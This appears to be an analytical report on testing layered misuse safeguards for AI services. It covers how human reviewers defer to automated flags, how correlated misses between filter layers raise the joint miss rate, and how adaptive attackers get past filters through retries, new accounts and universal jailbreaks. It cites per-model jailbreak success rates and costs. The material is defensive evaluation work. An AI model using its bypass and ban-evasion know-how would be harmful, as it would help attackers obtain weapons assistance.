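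Covert tests can detect large effects of this kind but not small ones. If miscues raise the miss rate from 37% to 58%, as Moher's figures imply, testers need about 85 planted cases with a miscue and 85 without for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 38%, they need about 550 of each. Few operators could plant that many covertly, so an announced experiment in which many reviewers judge the same cases is a better way to measure small effects.

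### Does experience protect reviewers?

Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, had 30 certified screeners and 31 students search for guns and knives. Half the participants used software that produced false alarms and miscues but never overlooked a threat. Detection sensitivity (d') was higher among students with the software than without it (1.49 versus 1.15), but nearly the same among screeners (2.33 versus 2.29). The difference in gains between the two groups fell just short of statistical significance, and each of the four conditions had only about 15 people.

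The screeners nevertheless followed the software more closely. Their compliance was 76%, against 58% for the students, and their reliance was 96%, against 88%. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that the screeners judged the software's accuracy better and used it to confirm their own decisions. A simpler explanation is that most of the flags were correct, so people who recognised weapons better would agree with the software more often even if they ignored it. To measure how far reviewers defer to flags, testers should therefore report compliance separately for true and false flags.

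The software also made the screeners more willing to reject bags. Their criterion fell from 0.43 to 0.17, which together with the d' values implies a hit rate of roughly 84% instead of 76% and a false alarm rate of 9% instead of 6%. A covert test without harmless cases would have measured only the higher hit rate, which would have looked like better detection.

Automated flags do not always help even novices. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices an aid that indicated whether a bag contained a weapon, but not where, and was right in 85% of cases. The aid made their overall performance slightly worse. They explain that even fairly reliable software may not help people who can do the task about as well without it. Operators should therefore measure their reviewers' unaided performance before buying an aid.

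### Changing when and how the flag appears

In most of the experiments so far, the flag appeared together with the case. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, also tested showing it after an initial judgement. Twenty volunteers searched 1,000 mammograms with the flags visible from the start. On another 1,000, they made their own judgement first, then saw any flag and could change their answer. A tenth of the images contained a cancer.

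Overall, the volunteers missed 29% of the cancers when they saw the prompt first and 21% when they made their own judgement first, with no increase in false alarms. The improvement came mainly from cases where the prompt was misplaced. When the prompt was correct, the volunteers missed more cancers if they judged first, 11% instead of 6%, perhaps because they were reluctant to abandon their first answer. Accurate software gives far more correct prompts than misplaced ones, so these extra misses could outweigh the benefit. An operator can check this by putting its own miss rates and its shares of correct and misplaced prompts into the formula for the overall miss rate.

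Making the prompts optional worked less well. In another experiment by Kunar, volunteers could choose to see the prompt after giving their own answer, and did so for only 34% of the images. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when prompts appeared automatically, though their false alarm rate was lower (17% instead of 30%). Reviewers may skip most of the software's assessments if they have to click a button to see them.

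Warnings have to be blunt to have much effect. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) told some volunteers that the prompts could cause them to miss a cancer. This mild warning changed little. A stronger warning included an explicit instruction to ignore the prompts. When half of the images contained a mass, it reduced both false alarms and the misses caused by misplaced prompts, without making correct prompts less useful. When only 10% did, it reduced false alarms but not misses. Real threats are much rarer than that, so a warning alone is unlikely to solve the problem of misses.

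The evidence on how certain a flag should sound is weaker. An Inside Precision Medicine article on mammography includes the suggestion that software should show users a confidence level for each result. In Patterson and Kunar's experiments, volunteers missed the fewest cancers when the message was the definite "Cancer Present" and appeared only on suspicious images. "Cancer Likely" did no better, and in one condition volunteers missed more cancers with it than with no message, which Patterson and Kunar could not explain. A single word expresses confidence crudely, and a calibrated percentage might work better, but an operator should test it on its own reviewers first.

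### Why AI support succeeded in Swedish breast screening

Adding software to a screening programme may still help, even if people use flags this badly. Older CAD had a poor record, and Patterson and Kunar cite a large study across several screening centres in which it brought no improvement. But a recent randomised trial in Sweden, called MASAI, had a much better result.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported in January 2026 the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to screening with AI support. The AI sorted examinations into those for one radiologist and those for two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. The false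 alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* says that earlier results from the trial showed 29% more cancers detected and 44% less reading work with AI.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This shows that AI support was not appreciably worse, but not that it was better. The published rates imply that screening with AI found roughly 75 more cancers, but that there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next round. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, so the rise in sensitivity probably overstates how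 many dangerous misses the AI prevented.

The trial is still far stronger evidence about the net effect than any of the laboratory studies, because it tested professionals at natural prevalence with real consequences. It doesn't contradict those studies, since radiologists may well have missed more of the cancers that the AI missed, but with a larger gain from those it found. The trial tested AI support as a package, so it can't show which part was responsible. Two likely reasons are better software and the fact that the AI determined how much human attention each examination received, with a second radiologist still available for some. In the laboratory experiments, flags only changed where a single person looked.

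### Flags and summaries in text reviews

Content moderators, fraud analysts and security analysts also work through queues of automated alerts, so some of these results should carry over. The cry-wolf effect seems most likely to, because it depends on the share of alerts that are right, which can be even lower in a moderation queue than at an airport. Omission errors matter less where staff see only flagged cases, but they can still happen within a case if the software highlights some messages or transactions and the reviewer skips the rest. Miscues can happen only when a case, such as a long conversation or a month of account activity, is large enough to contain a second, unmarked threat.

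These effects will probably differ in size in misuse review. Screeners in the Swiss experiments had 15 seconds per image, while an analyst may have several minutes and can look up the user's history. That should make it easier to catch a miscue. But reading 400 messages takes much longer than scanning an image, so an analyst is more tempted to read only the highlighted ones.

Unlike a flag, an AI-written summary can replace the material that the reviewer would otherwise read. A red frame leaves the rest of the bag visible. If a summary omits two threatening messages, a reviewer who doesn't open the full conversation can't find them, however careful they are. A summary that dwells on a user's violent short story and omits their questions about a real school would act like a miscue.

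A company could test this by planting the same kind of conversation in four versions: with a summary that includes the threat, with one that leaves it out, with one that describes something alarming but harmless instead, and with no summary. The logs should record whether the reviewer opened the full text and how much they viewed. If reviewers miss the omitted threats without opening the text, the company could require a full reading for the most serious categories. If they open the text and still miss the threats, the summary may be steering their attention. Showing it only after they make a first judgement might help, as it did in Kunar's mammogram study. Delaying the summary would lose much of the time it was meant to save, so a company might do this only for a random share of cases.

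Rereading a sample of real conversations that reviewers cleared based on summaries is useful, but it is a poor substitute for covert tests. If one conversation in 527 is harmful, as in the earlier queue, a sample of 1,000 would contain about two threats even if reviewers had caught none. Finding no missed threats in such a sample would therefore be very little evidence that the summaries are reliable.

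## Working out how often the whole filter misses

An operator may know how well each layer of a filter works without knowing how often an attack gets past all of them. To combine the layers' miss rates, the operator also needs to know how the layers are connected and whether they tend to miss the same attacks.

### Layers that block and layers that only flag

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, and a separate classifier would block 80% of them. Either can stop a request by itself, so a harmful request gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, that happens to 10% × 20% = 2% of harmful requests.

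Suppose a monitoring classifier flags 90% of harmful conversations. Human reviewers see only flagged conversations, and they recognise 80% of the harmful ones they see and ban those users. Both steps must succeed for a ban, so the chain catches 90% × 80% = 72% of harmful conversations, which is less than either step would catch alone.

Operators accept the extra misses because a chain raises far fewer false alarms. If the two steps have false alarm rates of 5% and 10%, again with independent errors, a chain acts against 0.5% of harmless conversations. Two blocking layers with the same rates would stop 14.5% of them.

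In an AI service, refusals, blocklists and classifiers that withhold answers are blocking layers. Flagging, review and banning form a chain, and a case can be lost at any step. If flagging, opening the case, judging it and carrying out the ban each work nine times in ten, the chain catches only 66% of cases. User reports help because they give a conversation another way into the review queue. If one reviewer catches 80% of cases, adding a second who is equally good would raise that to 96% if either could order a ban, but lower it to 64% if both had to agree.

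Many services use both arrangements. Of 1,000 harmful requests, the two blocking layers above would let 20 through, and the chain would catch about 14 of those. About six would go unnoticed, but all 20 users would already have received a harmful answer, so a tester should report both numbers.

Whether a verdict counts as a catch can also depend on what happens after it. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested software that checks an AI agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. One checker, a language model acting as a judge, sent 47 of 560 dangerous actions to human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if review counted as a catch and 9.8% if it counted as a miss. The test included no human reviewers, but if reviewers had stopped 80% of those 47 actions, the miss rate would have been about 3.1%.

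### When both layers miss the same attacks

The 2% figure for two blocking layers depends on the layers' errors being independent, which is unlikely if some attacks are hard for almost any layer to recognise. Suppose that 90% of attacks are easy to recognise and 10% are hard, and that the errors are independent within each kind.

| | Share of attacks | Model misses | Classifier misses | Both miss |
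|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy attacks | 90% | 2% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Hard attacks | 10% | 82% | 92% | 75.4% |
| All attacks | 100% | 10% | 20% | 7.8% |

The model still misses 10% of attacks overall and the classifier 20%, but 7.8% get past both, almost four times the 2% expected from multiplying the two rates. The classifier misses 20% of all attacks but 78% of those that get past the model. Adding it therefore cuts the filter's miss rate only from 10% to 7.8%, a much smaller gain than the operator would have expected. This result holds only for this mix of attacks, and an attacker who learns to send the hard kind will change the mix.

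In general, if m₁(x) and m₂(x) are the chances that each layer misses attack x, then

joint miss rate = average of m₁(x) × m₂(x) = (average m₁ × average m₂) + covariance

The covariance is the product of the two layers' differences from their average miss rates on each attack, averaged over all attacks. In the example, both layers' miss rates are 8 percentage points below their averages on easy attacks and 72 points above them on hard ones. The covariance is 0.9 × 0.08² + 0.1 × 0.72² = 0.0576, and adding it to 0.02 gives a joint miss rate of 0.0776. If the classifier's miss rate were lowest on the attacks that the model missed most often, the covariance would be negative and the joint miss rate would be below 2%.

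In a flag-and-review chain, a positive covariance increases the share of attacks caught. That share is the product of the two steps' hit rates plus the same covariance, so a chain with the miss rates in the table would catch 77.8% of attacks, compared with 72% if the covariance were zero. The share rises because the classifier has already missed many of the attacks that the reviewers would have missed, so those attacks never reach them. A tester can avoid estimating the covariance by measuring the reviewers' hit rate only on the harmful conversations that the classifier flags. In this example that rate is 86.4%, and 90% × 86.4% gives the same 77.8%.

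### What software and X-ray research found

This mathematics comes from safety engineering. A nuclear plant, for example, can have two protection programs, written by separate teams, either of which can shut the plant down. Engineers hoped that such programs would fail independently. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) review the research that tested this.

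In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Systems that took a majority vote among three versions were still about ten times as reliable on average as single versions, but some of these systems were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

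Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation in 1985. They defined the difficulty of an input as the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. For two programs developed independently by the same method, the joint failure rate is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of difficulty. Variance is never negative, so unless every input is equally difficult, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example in which a single program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0034% of inputs, but in the example they do so on 0.37%, about 110 times as often.

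In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative if one method works well on the inputs where the other tends to fail. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, and they concluded that engineers must measure the dependence between versions. The problem persists in AI-written software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems, in which a majority vote of five improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if failures were independent.

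Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied the idea to a person who reads mammograms with a computer aid. For each class of case, they took the reader's miss rates when the aid is right and when it is wrong, and weighted them by how often each happens, as in the earlier formula for prompts. They then averaged over the classes. Multiplying the reader's miss rate by the aid's would not have been enough, because the aid's marks can influence the reader. They illustrated the method with invented but realistic figures for patients who have cancer.

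| | Share of cancers | Aid misses | Reader misses when aid is right | Reader misses when aid is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult cases | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

The reader and the aid together miss 18.9% of the cancers. Nine in ten cases are easy, but making the aid ten times better on them lowers the miss rate only to 18.7%, because the reader does almost as well on easy cases without a correct mark from the aid. The same improvement on difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%. Even with a perfect aid, the reader would still miss 16.6%, because the reader sometimes dismisses a cancer that the aid has marked.

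These calculations assume that readers don't change their behaviour as the aid improves. They also treat all readers alike, which a later study suggests is wrong. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed decisions by 50 professionals on 180 mammograms, with and without an aid. On average the aid made no significant difference, but it helped the readers who were worse at telling cancers from harmless cases and hindered the better ones. An operator that tests only its best reviewers could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about whether an aid helps.

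### How often AI safeguards fail together

Yang's study gives the clearest comparison of similar and dissimilar layers. It covered four language models acting as judges and a layer of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text.

| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
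| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Judges from different companies missed the same cases about as often as judges from the same company, so buying from a second supplier may add little. The result for the rules is encouraging but less certain, because with only seven joint misses the true rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 2.6%, and Yang's formal test did not establish independence. On another team's set of risky code snippets, where every layer missed most cases, the rules and the judges missed the same cases more often than they would have if their misses were independent.

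To express what a stack is worth, Yang calculates the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. With review counted as a miss, two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules plus a judge 1.9 to 2.1. The model and classifier in the easy-and-hard example are worth 1.3.

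A layer's own miss rate was a poor guide to what it added. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's misses from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed. The easy-and-hard example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model's miss rate drops from 2% to 0.2% on easy attacks, or from 82% to 66% on hard ones. Either change lowers its overall miss rate from 10% to 8.4%, so the two would look equally good on a benchmark of the model alone. But the improvement on easy attacks lowers the joint miss rate only from 7.8% to 7.6%, while the one on hard attacks lowers it to 6.3%.

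Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked six layers of safeguards both separately and together. They used automated attacks on an older open model, which gave harmful answers to 74% of them when it had no safeguards. With a single layer added, the figure was between 65% and 75%, depending on the layer. Multiplying the six rates would predict that about 14% of attacks succeed against the full stack, but that counts the model's own resistance six times. A more careful estimate, which counted only the requests for which every layer had failed when tested alone, was 47%. When they attacked the full stack, 57% of attacks succeeded, which was lower than the 65% for the best single layer but higher than either estimate.

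False alarms also exceeded the estimate. When the layers of a seven-layer version were tested separately, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one layer. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to layers that alter the prompt or the model's instructions, which changes what the other layers check. No calculation from separate tests can predict such interactions.

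### What the Swiss cheese picture leaves out

Safety experts often draw layered protection as slices of Swiss cheese, where the holes are weaknesses and an accident happens when they line up. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) apply this picture to AI safeguards in *Second Key Update*, which updates the International AI Safety Report. Their slices are training, deployment measures such as classifiers, monitoring after deployment, and society's ability to cope with harm. They write that if one safeguard fails, the others may still succeed.

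As the picture shows, flawed layers can protect better together than alone. Even with strongly correlated misses, the model and classifier in the example let through 7.8% of attacks, compared with 10% for the model alone. But neither the drawing nor its caption shows how often the holes line up, which can matter more than the number of slices. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, and one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

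Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for aligning AI models with seven ways they could fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the failures are shared. Their analysis is theoretical and does not cover misuse filters, but one of their recommendations applies here: a less reliable technique can be worth more if it fails in different circumstances. If the operator in the example replaced the classifier with one that misses half of the easy attacks and half of the hard ones, the joint miss rate would fall from 7.8% to 5%. The replacement still has to catch some attacks, though. In Yang's test, a simple blocklist that missed 86% of dangerous actions added far less to the judges than the larger set of rules did.

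A flag or a watermark can't stop an attack by itself, although the Swiss cheese model makes each slice look as if it could. Flagging, review and banning form a single slice because all three must work to stop an attack, so adding another necessary step makes the slice's holes larger. A miss in one layer can also open a hole in another, since a reviewer may overlook a threat only because the software did not flag it. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed design for protecting government chatbots, adds a correlation factor to the usual multiplication of miss rates. This improves the estimate, but its accuracy depends on the factor's value, which has to be measured on the assembled filter.

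### What a tester has to record

To estimate the covariance, a tester needs both layers' verdicts on the same planted cases. With 500 cases, the easy-and-hard example would give roughly these counts:

| | Classifier misses | Classifier catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model misses | 39 | 11 | 50 |
| Model catches | 61 | 389 | 450 |
| Total | 100 | 400 | 500 |

The estimated covariance is the share of tests that both layers miss minus the product of their miss rates: 39/500 − (50/500 × 100/500) = 0.058. Testing each layer alone would give only the totals of 50 and 100 misses. Those totals are compatible with any number of joint misses from 0 to 50, so no amount of separate testing can determine the covariance.

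A blocked case normally goes no further, so nobody learns what the later layers would have done with it. To test the software layers, the operator can run every planted case through every layer and log each verdict, even after an earlier layer has blocked the case. Each layer must receive the input it would receive in normal use, including any changes that earlier layers make. To test human reviewers, the operator can add a random share of the unflagged planted cases to the review queue as user reports.

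Besides the classifier scores and reviewer decisions, the tester should record the kind of attack, the unprotected model's answer, the version of each software layer, the time, and the review team. The tester should also record escalations separately from blocks.

The unprotected model's answer shows whether a layer did anything. Four of Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven layers passed on the model's own answer to at least 96% of 800 adversarial prompts. They seemed to fail together almost perfectly because they rarely intervened. Versions matter because a supplier can change a model during a test. In Yang's study, 50 of 112 batches meant for one judge went to a different version of the model, usually with no other sign of the change. Time and team matter because misses can also coincide when a classifier is down on a night when the review team is short-staffed.

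If joint verdicts are unavailable, a tester can measure each layer separately on each kind of attack, multiply the miss rates within each kind, and average the results, weighted by how common each kind is. In the example this gives 7.8%, a much better estimate than 2%. Littlewood and colleagues advise treating such a figure as a lower limit, because some attacks within each kind will usually be harder than others for both layers.

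An operator can also use the records to decide what to fix first. The 39 cases that both layers missed should come before the 61 that only the classifier missed. But if engineers train both layers on the same 39 cases, the layers may become more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off in programs that engineers debug over time. Each version becomes more reliable, but the differences between versions may shrink. Using some of the cases to train only one layer might preserve more of the differences between the layers.

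A test with about 100 planted cases has roughly an 80% chance of distinguishing a joint miss rate of 7.8% from one of 2%. Better filters need far larger tests. If two layers each miss 1% of attacks and their misses are independent, both will miss the same attack about once in 10,000 attacks. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take about 30,000 cases without a joint miss. A test of that size is feasible for two pieces of software but not for human reviewers.

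## Testing against attackers who adapt

Adaptive attackers choose, repeat and change their attempts based on how the filter responds. An average miss rate describes a typical attack, which they have no reason to send, so the relevant figure is the miss rate on the attacks they can find and have the resources to carry out.

### Choosing the weakest route

Suppose people can reach a service by ten routes, such as different products, languages or file types. The filter misses 1% of harmful requests on nine of these routes and 30% on the tenth. A test that spreads its cases evenly across the routes will measure a miss rate of 3.9%, but an attacker who has found the tenth route gets through 30% of the time. If engineers made the other nine routes perfect, the average would fall to 3%, but this attacker would still get through just as often. In the earlier example of easy and hard attacks, someone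 who sends only the hard kind gets past both layers 75% of the time instead of 7.8%.

A tester should therefore report each route separately, but the worst result will partly reflect bad luck. If the true miss rate is 10% on each of ten routes and the tester plants 20 cases on each, at least one route will show a miss rate of 20% or more about three times in four. The tester should retest the worst route with new cases before calling it a weak spot.

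The least protected route may also be through another company. Even if only two of the 38 DNA suppliers in Esvelt's test had shipped the order, a determined buyer could still have obtained the DNA.

### Trying again and coming back

If each harmful request independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes n requests has a 1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ chance of succeeding at least once. For 50 requests, that chance is 64%.

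Bans change the sum because they limit the number of tries. If each try has a 2% chance of success and a 10% chance of a ban, most tries lead to neither and the attacker simply goes on. Only the tries that end the sequence matter, and two in twelve of those are successes:

chance of success before a ban = 2 / (2 + 10) = 17%

An account lasts about eight tries on average. The ban cuts the attacker's chance of success from 64% to 17% only if the attacker gives up afterwards. With five accounts, the chance is 1 − (10/12)⁵, or 60%, nearly as high as without bans. Some banned users do return. The attacker in the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first.

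An operator can improve several things here, and it is not obvious which helps most.

| Change to the filter | Chance of success with five accounts |
|---|---|
| No change | 60% |
| Success per try falls from 2% to 1% | 38% |
| Chance of a ban per try rises from 10% to 20% | 38% |
| Filter recognises half of returning users and blocks the new account | 41% |
| Filter recognises half of returning users and stops them for good | 28% |

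Recognising half of returning users helps about as much as halving the success rate, even if the attacker can open another account. It helps considerably more if recognition ends the attempt, for example because the operator passes the case to the police. A covert test that uses a fresh account for every planted request can't measure these effects. Testers would have to return after a ban and record whether anyone links the new account to the old one.

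### Why the tries are probably not independent

The 64% figure depends on every try having the same 2% chance, whatever happened on earlier tries. There are good reasons to doubt this, some of which would raise the figure and others lower it.

Some attackers may have no real chance of success. If one attacker in ten succeeds on 20% of tries and the other nine never do, the average is still 2%, but only about 10% of them will succeed within 50 tries. Attackers can also learn. If an attacker's chance starts at 2% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each try, the attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. An observed rate of 2% on first tries fits any of these cases.

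The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break AI models' safeguards. One set of results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 4,508 participants, who sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded with 2.8% of them. Only 1,179 participants (26%) ever succeeded. If all participants had been equally able and persistent, and the messages independent, 11 messages each would have been enough for 26% to succeed at least once, but participants sent more than 1,200 each on average. Many probably gave up early, which explains part of the gap, but skill must differ too, since the participants who succeeded averaged 133 successes each.

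The filter itself also varies. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, now regularly repeats its test of 542 biology prompts. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Between early October and early November, most models hardly changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%. An attacker who returns a month later may therefore face a different filter, and a tester's result may be out of date.

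Testers can avoid assuming that tries are independent by planting whole campaigns instead of single requests. Each campaign gets a fixed budget, say 50 tries over two weeks with up to five accounts, and counts as one success or one failure. This approach loses little precision. If 30 campaigns of 50 tries all fail, the chance that a campaign succeeds could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Treating the same 1,500 tries as independent gives an upper limit of 0.2% per try, which over 50 tries comes to the same 9.5%. The first calculation works however the tries within a campaign are related, but the testers must be as skilled and persistent as the attackers the operator is worried about.

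### Measuring effort instead of a rate

Another approach is to measure how much effort or money it takes to find the first reliable failure. Two filters with the same miss rate can differ greatly on this measure. Suppose two filters each let through 2% of harmful requests. Every attempt against the first has a 2% chance of success, while the second always lets through one approach in 50 and always blocks the others. Someone who needs 72 answers must make about 3,600 tries against the first filter, and would collect about 360 bans at the rates above. They would need about 50 tries to find the approach that works against the second filter, and 71 more to get the remaining answers.

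Testers call such an approach a universal jailbreak if it works on a wide range of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, looks for universal jailbreaks in leading AI systems by having testers pose as attackers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the testers found one in every system whose safeguards they tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

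The institute measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public, while the second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack. A miss rate would not show this progress, because both models were bypassed.

The 40-fold improvement comes from comparing two models in one of the best-defended areas. The UK government's December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes it too broadly as an improvement "between model generations". The institute reports much less progress for some other models and kinds of request. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in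 robustness, and the institute attributes most of the difference to how much work the developer put into safeguards.

Effort is also an imperfect measure. The seven-hour figure comes from one skilled team, with no indication of how much other teams' times would vary. The institute expects a novice to take far longer. But once somebody publishes a working attack, the next attacker may need only a few minutes, so the difficulty of finding an attack protects a service only until the attack spreads.

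### What a price of $14,000 means

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, measures attackers' effort in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in July 2026 for help in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. They built 1,000 attacks by randomly combining known elements, and an experienced tester wrote another 500 by hand. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one of the five domains.

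| Model | Random attacks that qualified, of 1,000 | Expert attacks that qualified, of 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The gap is far too large to be sampling error. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, concludes that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so the safety of the whole field depends on the weakest model attackers can access. On these figures, an attacker who tried all four models would pay roughly the price of the cheapest.

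The dollar amounts are much less certain than the ranking. The summary gives a price of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain. The technical report's more careful estimate is $206, because it discounts near-duplicates and includes the cost of confirming that an attack works reliably. That estimate assumes an attacker who tries each candidate attack on eight requests and pays for a full check only if at least half succeed. An attacker who skips the quick check would pay $954. All three figures assume access to FAR.AI's tools.

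The figure of $14,000 is a lower limit based on the rule of three. If none of 1,000 candidates works, at most about 3 in 1,000 of all such candidates do, so an attacker drawing from the same pool should expect to try at least 333. The limit is the cost of testing that many. Timm and colleagues report the same $14,200 for every combination of model and domain in which they found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini. The limit therefore reflects the size of the test more than the strength of any one model, and a larger test without a success would have produced a higher limit.

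The biology result for Grok and Gemini is also somewhat doubtful. Software graded the answers, and in a check against human judgement it missed 20 of 60 harmful biology answers. If it missed harmful answers at the same rate for every attack, an attack that always worked would score about 67%, below the 75% mark. The rate must vary somewhat, since ten attacks did reach that mark on the older Grok 4.3. The results for Claude and GPT seem more reliable, because people who reviewed 100 random answers from an earlier model of each family confirmed no successful attack.

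Timm and colleagues left out attacks that change in response to the model's replies, which is their study's most important limitation on the question of adaptation. Their attacker picks from a fixed list, while the UK institute's experts could learn as they went. Seven hours of an expert's time at an invented rate of $200 an hour would cost $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's limit. The two figures concern different models, so they don't conflict, but they show that a skilled attacker might be able to spend less than the "over $14,000" FAR.AI gives.

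### Results for the newest models

Gray Swan's tracker reports the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards on models released in November 2026. The last two columns show what that chance would mean for someone who made 50 independent attempts.

| Model | Chemical, one try | Biological, one try | Chemical, 50 tries | Biological, 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 51% | 77% |
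| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 69% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 95% | 96% |

When an attacker tries once to get help with chemical weapons, Gemini 4 Neon is four times as likely as GPT-6.2 Astra to fail to stop them. Over 50 tries, the ratio falls to less than two, so a large difference in miss rates may matter little against a patient attacker. The 50-try figures are rough, for the reasons above. They also don't account for bans, and they treat one harmful answer as a success, although a weapon would probably take many.

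In a public contest that Gray Swan held in the second half of November, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Over 50 independent tries, the chance of at least one success would be 14% at the lower rate and nearly 100% at the higher one. When miss rates are already very low, reducing them further therefore still helps against repeated attempts.

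An adaptive attacker may also get past one layer, leaving the next to stop the attack by itself. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why testers should check the layers separately. With all its safeguards on, the model refused every request in a test about evading DNA screening. With the outer classifiers off, an early version rarely refused. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions from OpenAI a week later. The updated model refused every request even without the outer classifiers, but a test of the complete filter would have given a perfect score both before and after the update.

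These figures don't distinguish a bypass that yields one vague answer from one that makes an attacker much more capable. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading bypasses by the capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. With such grades, an operator could weigh a serious failure more heavily than many trivial ones combined.

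### From test effort to expected misuse

An operator still has to decide whether seven hours, or $14,000, is enough, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do so. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. The paper's example, which the UK institute helped to write, concerns a hypothetical AI assistant and novices who would need weeks or months to cause large-scale harm.

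First, experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that such a novice would plausibly make. Paid testers try to get the requests answered, and the developer records how many each tester has completed after each hour. Frequent bans would interrupt the testers and make the results erratic, so instead of banning them, the developer tells them when they would have lost their account and adds a time penalty. The penalty is based on how long a second team takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust it to account for illegal methods that the team can't use.

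The developer then converts time into risk. If attackers make a attempts a year, each success causes damage D, and an attacker who spends time t succeeds with probability p(t), then

expected damage per year = a × D × average of p(t) over the attackers

Safeguards enter as a delay. Suppose an attacker without obstacles would make Q requests a day, and getting past the safeguards for r requests takes an extra time E(r). The attacker then makes the same progress as before, only later:

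p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q)

In an invented example, ten people a year start an attempt, and half of those remaining give up every 30 days. An attempt needs 90 requests at three a day, and anyone who completes them succeeds. Getting past the filter adds 20 days, and replacing banned accounts adds 40.

| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist | Successes a year |
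|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Safeguards but no bans | 50 | 31% | 3.1 |
| Safeguards and bans | 90 | 12.5% | 1.3 |
| No assistant at all | 120 | 6% | 0.6 |

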